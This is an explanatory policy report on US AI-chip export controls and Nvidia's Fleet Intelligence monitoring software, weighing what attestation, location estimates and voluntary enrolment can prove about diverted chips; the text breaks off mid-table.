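# What opt-in monitoring of AI chips can prove about their location and use

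## Export controls, diverted chips and optional monitoring software

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending certain advanced processors to certain countries. They date from 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences to export some of the most powerful computing chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The controlled chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit training and running AI models because they do very large numbers of calculations at once. The US company Nvidia designs the best-known ones.

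The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said the country would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind its flagship at the time, to approved customers in China, and would take 25% of the proceeds. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, opened licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules for other destinations. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk in those five countries of diversion, which means moving a chip to a place, user or use that the export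 rules do not allow.

To find diverted chips, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own admissions of violations. It also carries out end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and are being used as declared. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described these methods in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). They do catch smugglers, and indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes. Feldgoise thinks it would be impossible to stop smuggling completely, and says the aim is to find and break up the large rings. He judges that the system is struggling to do even that for AI chips. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025.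 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, which gives US law enforcement fewer chances to notice or stop a diversion. The designer also often sells to someone other than the end user. A chip may go first to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is another chance for it to be diverted. For example, in November 2026 Nvidia had to tell its manufacturing partners to stop shipping in order to halt server deliveries to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to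 an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

A designer in that position can be wrong about its own customers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips now under US investigation, was diverting them to China. He added that recent press reports had raised further questions and that Nvidia was looking into them. The operator, the company that runs the servers containing a chip, is best placed to know where the chip has ended up. If the operator is also under suspicion, its word is weak evidence, so it would be useful for the chip itself to supply evidence of its location.

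### Nvidia's software, from opt-in to requirement

Lawmakers pressed for such evidence before Nvidia offered any. In May 2025, eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill was still a proposal in late October 2026.

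Nvidia publicly opposed hardware controls that summer. Its August 2025 post, *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware*, argued against giving GPUs a "kill switch", a feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. The post considered optional software acceptable if it ran with the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia also had to worry about its standing in China, where American calls for location checks had led the top cybersecurity regulator to summon the company and ask whether its products contained backdoors.

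Nvidia confirmed on 10 December 2025 that it had monitoring software for its chips, a day after Reuters revealed it. The company described an opt-in service that customers install themselves, built around an open-source program that outsiders can inspect. It presented the service as a maintenance tool for data centers that tracks power consumption and finds hot spots and failing parts. An Nvidia official told Reuters about the software's use against smuggling, in a story The Star carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software would time a chip's exchanges with Nvidia's servers and use the delay to estimate which country the chip was in.

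When Nvidia announced the software, it said "There is no kill switch." The chip would send data to Nvidia, but Nvidia's servers could not write anything back. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that if Nvidia saw one of its GPUs reporting from China, it could not turn the chip off, though the data would probably help it work out how the chip had got there. The software therefore produces evidence for people to act on, whether at Nvidia, at BIS or in a prosecutor's office, and its value against diversion depends on how good that evidence is.

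Nvidia made its monitoring service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the launch on 13 May. The service was free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data center GPUs and to the tenants who rent them, and early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, had already tried it. At launch it covered three generations of chip: Hopper, Blackwell and the newest, Vera Rubin. Attestation, in which a chip digitally signs a statement of its identity and firmware and a server checks that statement against known good values, worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Operators with Hopper chips could therefore install the software and let the chips report, but without that check.

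Nvidia then expanded the service in a series of updates, according to the release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*. Version 1.4 added support for two older chip families, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, which the software had previously rejected. Version 1.5 let users request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. The signature adds little for maintenance staff, who can look at the dashboard, but it is more useful to an operator that wants to give its records to an outsider, such as a supplier or a regulator.

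Enrolment remained the operator's choice until November 2026, when that began to change. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The announcement explicitly linked the tool to smuggling and diversion, and said that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider compliance package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter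 controls.

The same announcement said that more than 100,000 GPUs were under Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no overall total for comparison, and no breakdown by country or type of operator. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out coverage, meaning the share of a defined set of chips, such as those in Malaysia, that is enrolled. Nvidia also said it would continue to verify products in person at customer sites after shipment, so it is not relying on the software alone. Huang was more cautious still in his testimony three days later, writing that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling by itself.

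The same controls cover other makers' chips, including AMD's MI325X, which the January 2026 rule mentions. According to Converge Digest, AMD, Intel and several startups are building competing systems for telemetry and reliability in large AI clusters. Operators can use such telemetry to check whether their chips are healthy and busy, but it does not by itself show a regulator where the chips are. These systems are therefore not evidence of whether AMD or Intel has a location service comparable to Nvidia's. CSET's researchers discuss the timing method as a way of locating AI chips in general, and any maker that offered it on the same terms as Nvidia would face the same problems of voluntary enrolment.

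### Three questions about an operator

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has bought 1,000 controlled GPUs and enrolled 600 of them in the optional monitoring, and all 600 report from Malaysia. An official checking whether the company is obeying the export rules has three things to find out.

1. Where is this chip? The official can ask this of each of the 600 in turn, and a report from the chip bears on it directly.
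2. Where are the operator's other chips? The remaining 400 may be in the next room, in a warehouse awaiting installation or in China.
3. Who is using the computing power? All 1,000 chips could stay in Malaysia while a customer in China runs its work on them over the internet.

These match the workarounds that worry Congress. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, opened the hearing of 3 December by naming smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. A smuggled chip is in the wrong place, so a true report of its location would expose it. An intermediary can keep part of a shipment where it promised and send the rest onward, and true reports about the part it kept would not expose the rest. Remote access requires no movement of hardware. Scott referred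 to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on AI models.

In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). A location estimate can't show whether a partner complies, because a GPU can serve Chinese or non-Chinese customers without leaving its declared rack. Checking compliance takes customer contracts, billing records and some knowledge of who owns the customers. The announcement of 30 November likewise covered remote access under a separate heading from Fleet Intelligence.

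### Measuring evidence with a likelihood ratio

People tend to ask of a report whether it "proves" compliance, and almost nothing does in that sense. It is more useful to ask how far the report should move someone who is unsure. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the operator is compliant) ÷ P(evidence, if the operator is diverting)

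To use it, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 80% of compliant operators would produce a certain report and only 8% of diverting operators would, the report is 10 times as likely to come from a given compliant operator as from a given diverting one. An official who considered compliance and diversion equally likely before seeing the report should now put the odds of compliance at 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

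The conclusion still depends on what the official believed before seeing the report. If other intelligence had already persuaded the official that diversion was four times as likely as compliance, the same report would bring the odds to 10 to 4 in favour of compliance, or about 71%. That is a large change, but it leaves more than one chance in four that the operator is diverting chips, and few officials would close a case with that much doubt.

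A report that an honest company would send can also be worthless as evidence. If 95% of compliant operators and 95% of diverting operators would send it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report doesn't change the odds of diversion. A report is stronger evidence the harder it would be for a diverting operator to produce.

The ratio depends on which hypotheses the official is comparing, so the same report can be strong evidence on one question and little or no evidence on another. If a chip in China would rarely be able to appear to be in Malaysia, each report from the 600 enrolled Malaysian chips is good evidence about where that chip is. The reports may have a ratio close to 1 on where the 400 unenrolled chips are, because a company that had shipped those 400 to China would have every reason to enrol the 600 it kept. The ratio is also close to 1 on who is using the chips, since renting a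 chip to a Chinese developer does not change its location.

The reports locate 600 chips, but together they may be little better than a single report as evidence that the company is honest. Two pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 each combine to 100 only if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the operator is compliant, learning the first doesn't help us predict the second. The company enrolled all 600 chips in a single decision, so every report reflects the same motive.

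## What a report from an enrolled chip proves

Suppose the official picks one of the 600 enrolled GPUs in Malaysia, a Blackwell chip, and asks the operator for its record. Part of that record comes from the chip, with a hard-to-forge signature. Software on the operator's server collected most of the rest, and someone at the operator may have typed in the location. These parts deserve different amounts of trust, although the dashboard shows them side by side.

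### From the chip to the dashboard

Monitoring begins when the operator installs Nvidia's agent, a small open-source program, on the server that contains the GPU. An administrator then gets a token from Nvidia's website and runs a command that exchanges it for the credentials the agent needs to send data. Nvidia's *Usage*, a page of the agent's manual, describes these steps. The server, which Nvidia calls a node, appears in the operator's inventory one to five minutes later, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*.

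The agent sends two kinds of data. The first is telemetry, such as power draw, temperature, errors and how busy the chip is. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that these readings pass from the GPU through its driver and Nvidia's management software to the agent. All of that software runs on a machine the operator controls, and Nvidia does not say that the chip signs the readings, so they are only as trustworthy as that machine.

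The second kind is the evidence for attestation, which the chip does sign. Nvidia outlined the process when it launched the service, and Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, which lists the fields in a node's record, fills in the checks:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The exchange includes a nonce, a number meant for a single use, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
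2. The GPU signs the measurements. Its certificate leads back to Nvidia, which vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate, including whether Nvidia has revoked it. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls these "golden" measurements.
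5. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

A pass is strong evidence that the report came from a genuine Nvidia GPU, because someone faking it would have to extract a real chip's signing key or find a flaw in the scheme. A pass is also strong evidence that the GPU's firmware matched Nvidia's reference values when the check ran.

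To connect that chip to a particular export, the official could use a list of serial numbers from the sale. The record includes a serial number for each GPU, but it is part of the data that the agent reads from the server. The signed claims contain a separate device identifier, so Nvidia would have to confirm that the two belong to the same chip. Serial numbers in the inventory can also be wrong by accident. Nvidia had to fix a bug in version 1.3 that showed duplicates for its GB200 chips.

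The firmware result is narrow too, because it covers the GPU but not the operating system or the agent. This weakness is common in attestation. A draft internet standard posted through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) warns that a server can often pass such a check even if someone has replaced the agent running on it. So a pass doesn't show that the telemetry sent with it is genuine.

The operator can give all this to an outsider as a signed report. Nvidia's *CLI guide*, the manual for its command-line tool, explains how to download a signed inventory file and verify the signature with a public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the entries are true, so a file in which the operator had entered a false location would still have a valid signature.

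### What is missing for Hopper chips

Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips or the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips. These chips still report their serial number, power draw, temperature and activity, and the server still reports its network address. But the official gets no signed evidence that the entries come from a particular genuine chip or that its firmware is intact. Nothing cryptographic prevents an operator from falsifying these records, so a report from one of these chips is close to being the operator's own statement in a standard format.

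The gap matters because Hopper includes the H200, which the US government agreed to license to approved customers in China. The service therefore gives its weakest evidence for many of the chips whose location BIS most wants to check.

Hopper hardware can produce attestation reports. The documentation for NVFlare, Nvidia's software for training models across several organisations, lists the H100, a Hopper chip, among the GPUs it can attest (NVFlare's *Confidential Computing*). This attestation works in confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from others with access to the machine. Fleet Intelligence's attestation, according to Nvidia's installation instructions, applies to systems outside that mode. An operator with Hopper chips might therefore be able to supply signed evidence without Fleet Intelligence, but it would have to arrange this separately, and the official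 would have to know to ask for it.

An official also shouldn't read every missing pass as a failure. The record has separate labels for chips that are unverified, pending, unsupported or unknown. It is normal for a Hopper chip to have no pass, but the official would want an explanation if a Blackwell chip passed every day for months and then stopped.

### Where the location comes from

Nvidia said when it announced the software in December 2025 that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. The location must then come from another source. A node's record has fields for city, country, region and coordinates, but Nvidia does not explain in its list of fields how the service fills them in. The documentation and press reports point to three possible sources.

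#### The operator's own entry

Operators group their servers into compute zones, which usually correspond to a data center or a cloud region. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* explains that a customer's administrator can set a zone's city, country and coordinates, and the command-line tool can do the same. Neither set of instructions mentions any check on what the administrator enters.

It is unclear whether servers inherit their zone's location. Nvidia's example of the command sets a zone's location to Baltimore, and its sample record for a node has the same city and coordinates. The match may only reflect a reused placeholder. The release notes for version 1.9 mention separate fields for a node's location and its zone's location, so the two could also come from different sources.

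#### The server's internet address

The agent collects the server's public IP address, and commercial databases can match such addresses to places. pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026), a page on a public index of code, shows that the agent has a function that looks up a provider from that address. The page doesn't connect the function to the location field, and the machine record it describes contains no location.

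An IP address is weak evidence of where a chip is. It shows where a server's traffic joins the public internet, and an honest multinational may send traffic from several countries through one gateway. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), an earlier or parallel version of the draft standard, describes location by IP address as easily spoofed and not rooted in hardware.

#### The time a reply takes

Press accounts describe a better method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that Fleet Intelligence combines its telemetry with communications latency and other measurements to estimate where equipment is. That fits what an Nvidia official told Reuters a year earlier. According to PC Gamer's account of the Reuters story, the feature would also use the confidential computing capabilities of Nvidia's GPUs.

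A latency-based location estimate relies on the fact that signals have a maximum speed. The reply travels out and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message and gets a reply in a 5-millisecond round trip, the source can be at most 500 km away by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, the limit is 750 km. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, could reply that fast. A chip in Hainan, China, almost 2,000 km away, would need about 20 milliseconds by fibre.

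The same measurement doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore and part of Indonesia are also within 500 km. Timing from several servers narrows the area, but showing that a chip is outside China will generally be easier than showing which side of a Southeast Asian border it is on. Congestion or a roundabout route can delay a reply from a nearby chip, so a long delay doesn't rule out China, but it isn't much evidence that the chip is there either.

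A fast reply locates only the device that sent it. For the location estimate to apply to a particular GPU, the server has to time a reply that only that GPU could have produced, such as a fresh nonce signed with the chip's own key. Processing time adds to the delay, which enlarges the area where the chip could be but doesn't make the result wrong.

#### Is the location tied to the attested chip?

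Nvidia's documents do not settle this. They describe the nonces and signatures needed for a tied result, but not timing the signed exchange. pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026) documents the evidence that version 1.2.1 of the agent collects, which includes a certificate, a nonce and driver and firmware versions, but has no field for location. Nvidia's listed claims for a completed attestation do not include location either. The release notes mention latency metrics, added in version 1.5, but give their purpose as monitoring performance and troubleshooting the flow of data from the agent.

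The layout of a node's record suggests a looser connection between attestation and location. The record gives attestation results for each GPU but a single location for the whole server. It shows when the last integrity check took place but gives no date for the location, so an official could see a recent pass next to a location that somebody entered months earlier.

Nvidia may still have a stronger method. Only the agent is open source, and Nvidia's cloud service could estimate location from information that the public code doesn't reveal. The agent's documentation also dates from April 2026, months before Nvidia openly presented the tool as a defence against smuggling. But an official can't assume that a report has a safeguard Nvidia hasn't described.

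Uncertainty about how Nvidia determines a chip's location greatly weakens that location as evidence. Suppose that 95% of chips in Malaysia would show a Malaysian location whichever method Nvidia uses. If operators enter the location themselves, perhaps 95% of chips secretly in China would show one too, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If Nvidia times replies signed by the chip, perhaps only 1% of chips in China could show one, and the ratio is 95. An official who considers the two methods equally likely has to average the two percentages for chips in China, which gives 48% and a ratio of only about 2.

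These percentages are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. A thousand more reports made by the same unknown method would barely help. Asking Nvidia how it obtained the location could raise the ratio from 2 to 95, or show that the entry was worthless.

### How continuous the record is

Integrity checks run once a day or on demand. Telemetry arrives in near real time, and the agent sends regular heartbeats that show it is still running, so a long gap in the reports is easy to notice. Removing a GPU from a server, shipping it to another country and running it there would normally interrupt the reports for much longer than a day.

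A heartbeat shows that the agent is working, but not that the same GPU is still beside it. On newer chips, the daily check gives evidence that the same GPU is still there. For a Hopper chip, the official has only the agent's readings.

An interruption in reporting leaves the official with no evidence for that period. Nvidia provides a command that removes an agent's credentials and ends its reporting, and suggests using it when, for example, taking a machine out of service. An operator can also run the agent offline and save readings to files, which suits data centers without network access. These files can document activity, but Nvidia can't use them to time a live reply.

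The service keeps enough history to make such interruptions visible. Its default retention period was 365 days in version 1.1, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Since version 1.7, operators have been able to set the service to remove offline machines automatically, but it logs the removals and still includes the machines in inventory reports. An official who wants to know whether a chip was continuously present should therefore ask for its history, since a report for a single day does not cover the day before.

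### What power and activity data suggest about use

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. Some of this data roughly indicates what work a chip is doing. A GPU that draws little power and shows no activity is probably idle. Heavy use of a GPU's double-precision circuits suggests scientific computing, and activity in the graphics engine suggests rendering.

AI work shows up mainly in the tensor cores, the circuits that carry out the large matrix calculations in neural networks. When they work on integers, the chip is probably running a finished model that its developer has compressed to use less memory. Half-precision activity is less informative, since Nvidia associates it with both training and running models.

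Traffic between chips is another clue. The agent counts the bytes sent in each direction over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs in the same system. Hundreds of chips working at high power for weeks, with steady traffic between them, would fit a large training run. Activity that rises and falls with the working day would look more like a service answering users' requests. But these patterns overlap, because a company can train in short bursts, and a large model may need several GPUs even to answer questions.

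The readings are most useful for checking what an operator has declared. If a company told BIS that its GPUs rendered films but their tensor cores were constantly busy, BIS would have good reason to ask more. The data center's electricity bills offer an outside check on how busy the GPUs were, because heavily used GPUs draw a lot of power, but the bills cannot confirm what type of calculation the chips were doing.

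The readings also can't identify the customer. A developer in Kuala Lumpur and one in Shanghai who rented the same servers to train the same model would produce nearly identical readings, because the chips would be doing the same work. Nothing on Nvidia's list gives a customer's name, nationality or location. Nvidia suggests that energy data can show which tenants use the most power, but the operator must combine the readings with its own rental records to do that.

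Two other features come closer to identifying a user. Operators can attach tags to a server, and a tag could contain a customer's name, but the operator would be the only source for it. Cloud tenants can also use Fleet Intelligence, and the release notes distinguish a tenant's access from a cloud provider's. A tenant's account could show who signed up to monitor certain machines, but not whether that tenant was working for someone else or reselling the computing power.

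### CSET's four criteria

CSET reviewed five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. Geolocation mechanisms include satellite positioning, methods based on network connections, and the timing method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET found that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The rest fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

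The answer matters in practice because CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. Feldgoise did not define the criteria in the interview, but their ordinary meanings are enough to judge whether Fleet Intelligence meets them.

The service's clearest strength is that it can repeat its check of an attested chip every day, at little extra cost, without sending anyone to the site. Nvidia's signatures let an outsider verify that a chip passed attestation and that a report is authentic, but the outsider cannot verify a location without knowing how Nvidia determined it.

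Nvidia's published documents give no error rate for location and no margin of error around the coordinates, so the accuracy of the location estimates can't be judged from them. A country-level estimate may be enough to rule out China, but coordinates with four decimal places look far more precise than a timing method could justify.

The service is most likely to fail on security. Attestation protects the identity and firmware of newer chips well, but it protects their location only if the location is tied to the attestation. A location entry that an administrator can edit offers no useful security, and a location taken from an IP address is not much more secure.

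Based on the documents alone, Fleet Intelligence is an inventory management tool with good attestation for recent chips, and CSET puts inventory tools among the methods that fail. Press reports don't rule out that the service times replies signed by the chip. If it does, its location check could qualify as ping-based verification. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the method and stating the source, date and margin of error with each location. But Feldgoise warned that even ping-based verification has serious limitations, and he recommended supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicions.

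The grades in the table apply to Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips that have passed attestation. For Hopper and older chips, the first two grades drop to weak.

| Claim | What a valid report supports | What it leaves open | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Strong: a particular genuine Nvidia GPU replied to the check | Which sale and export licence the chip belongs to | Nvidia's confirmation of the serial number, matched to shipping records |
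| Firmware integrity | Strong: the GPU's firmware matched Nvidia's reference values at the time of the check | The state of the agent and the rest of the server | Attestation that also covers the server and its software |
| Country | Uncertain: weak if the operator entered it or it came from an IP address, potentially strong if Nvidia timed signed replies | How and when Nvidia obtained the location | A published method, timed replies signed by the chip, or a site visit |
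| Continuous presence | Moderate: daily checks and heartbeats make a long absence visible | Where the chip was while it was not reporting | The full history, maintenance records and a fresh check on its return |
| Activity | Moderate: how hard the chip worked and roughly what kind of calculation it did | The purpose of the work, and whether the server reported honestly | Job logs and electricity bills |
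| User | Almost nothing | Who rented the chip, and on whose behalf | Contracts, billing records and checks on the customer's ownership |

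## Who enrols, and what enrolled chips say about the rest

Even if all 600 of the Malaysian cloud company's enrolled GPUs are where they should be, the official still has to account for the other 400. The usual objection to optional monitoring is that smugglers will not install the software. An operator that has sent chips to China has nothing to gain from letting them report, so diverted chips will mostly be among those that never enrol.

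The objection is strongest against the idea that monitoring deters smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks can help enforcement by flagging chips outside their intended locations, which produces leads, and by raising the cost of smuggling, because smugglers have to spend resources on evading the checks. If the checks are optional, a smuggler can avoid them without spending anything, by not enrolling.

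The objection also invalidates any estimate for the whole stock of chips that treats the enrolled ones as typical. It doesn't affect findings about the enrolled chips themselves, which are just as reliable whatever the owners of other chips do.

Those findings could include some diversions, because the person who diverts a chip isn't always the one who enrolled it. An employee might steal GPUs from an honest operator, or a company that buys the operator's used servers might send them on to China. Tenants can also enrol machines they rent, so the cloud company doesn't always decide whether a machine is enrolled. Such cases are probably a small part of smuggling, but optional monitoring could catch some of them.

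### What 100,000 enrolled chips say about 10 million

Call a chip "in place" if it is somewhere the export rules allow. The share of all chips in place is then an average over the enrolled and the unenrolled:

share in place = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Here c is coverage, p is the share of enrolled chips in place and q is the share of unenrolled chips in place. Monitoring can measure p, and anyone who knows the total number of chips can work out c. But monitoring gives no direct information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

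cp ≤ share in place ≤ cp + (1 − c)

For the company in Malaysia, c is 60% and p is 100%, so between 60% and 100% of its chips are in place.

Applying the same formula to all of Nvidia's eligible chips requires the total number of them, which Nvidia has not given, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists Nvidia's revenue from data center computing: $11.3 billion in fiscal year 2023, $38.9 billion in 2024, $102.3 billion in 2025 and $111 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025. The total is $263.5 billion.

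Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a press report that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, $263.5 billion would buy 7.8 million GPUs. The true number is probably higher, because Megaspeed's price included the rest of the server and Nvidia has sold chips for another year since, although operators have presumably retired some of the oldest ones. Ten million is a reasonable round figure, and more likely too low than too high.

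Nvidia has a little over 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence, about 1% of all chips. Even if every one of them is in the right country, the share of all chips in the right country could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. If 1% of the enrolled chips were in the wrong country, those bounds would only change to 0.99% and 99.99%.

Enrolment records alone can't show where unenrolled chips are. If only 1% of Nvidia's chips were enrolled, the records couldn't rule out that the other 99% were in the wrong place. That is implausible, but the reasons for dismissing it come from other knowledge, such as who bought the chips. When a share c of the chips is enrolled, the upper and lower bounds on the share in place always differ by 1 − c, so better location technology wouldn't narrow the gap. To guarantee from monitoring alone that at least 95% of a set of chips is in place, at least 95% of the set has to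 be enrolled.

It therefore matters which chips the official asks about. Most of the 10 million are of little interest to someone looking for smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Of the computing power added since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If Nvidia's chips follow the same pattern, about 1.8 million of the 10 million are outside the United States and China. Even if all 100,000 enrolled chips were among them, coverage would be under 6%, and the bounds would run from about 6% to 100%.

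The bounds become useful for smaller sets, such as one operator's chips or the chips exported under one licence. Coverage of these sets could realistically reach 90% or more, and the number of chips sold is on record.

#### Why a large number of volunteers doesn't help

If an official had picked 100,000 of the 10 million chips at random and found every one in place, the official could be 95% confident that no more than about 300 of the 10 million were out of place. Pollsters use similar reasoning to describe whole countries after questioning a few thousand people, whom they try to choose at random. The same result from 100,000 volunteered chips wouldn't support that conclusion, because of the selection effect. Operators who choose to let others observe their chips may differ from those who don't, including in whether their chips are in place.

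Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken about 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be almost 5% of 10 million. If smuggled chips were as likely to enrol as any others, about 4,700 of the 100,000 enrolled chips would be smuggled. Nvidia has not reported finding any. If it looked and found none, the natural explanation would be that smugglers had not enrolled their chips, so the result would be poor evidence that smuggling was rare.

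### Estimates that don't depend on volunteers

Researchers who want to know how many chips are smuggled have to use traces that smugglers leave unintentionally, such as court records, advertisements and customs data. Those are incomplete too. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg and said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is under water. The true total would be twice the known total in the first case and ten times the known total in the second.

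Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. In physical chips, the central estimate is 466,000 and the range is 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. Its middle assumption is that 25% of all diversion has been discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). This method gives an estimate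 of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate is based on sales within China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, to get 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first because court cases often state exact quantities.

The seller-counting method came from an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs per listing for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers warned that the data was patchy and probably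 unreliable. They combined it with press reports in a probabilistic model. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their result for 2024 as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's own figure for 2024, 169,000 chips, supports the CNAS estimate less than an independent figure would, because Epoch AI reused much of the CNAS model of the resale market and some of its numbers. An error in the assumed sales per dealer would push both estimates in the same direction.

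Customs records are a more independent source. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers who hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but declare it on arrival in China would produce a gap like that. At $34,000 per GPU, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 95,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch AI's total.

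Juniewicz says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. It doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs agencies can record an honest shipment differently, and not every server contains controlled chips. Malaysia might list a port along the way as the destination, for example, while China lists Malaysia as the place the goods came from. But a discrepancy of this size is a good reason to look harder at Malaysia, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to enrol.

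For now, enrolment records can't improve these estimates. Even if all 100,000 enrolled chips are in place, up to 9.9 million of the 10 million could still be missing. The top of Epoch AI's range is already much lower, at about a ninth of that number.

### The chance that an enrolled operator diverts

Turned around, the objection is good news for an operator that enrols. If smugglers really won't install the software, a company that has installed it probably isn't a smuggler. Three quantities determine how far that reasoning goes:

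- d is the share of operators that divert some of their chips.
- h is the enrolment rate of compliant operators.
- s is the enrolment rate of diverting operators.

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an enrolled operator is diverting chips:

P(diverts, given that it enrols) = ds ÷ (ds + (1 − d)h)

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 operators divert chips and that half of the compliant ones enrol. There are then 50 diverting operators and 950 compliant ones, of which 475 enrol. The result depends on how many of the 50 diverting operators also enrol.

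| Enrolment rate of diverting operators (s) | Diverting operators enrolled | Compliant operators enrolled | Chance that an enrolled operator diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 475 | 0% |
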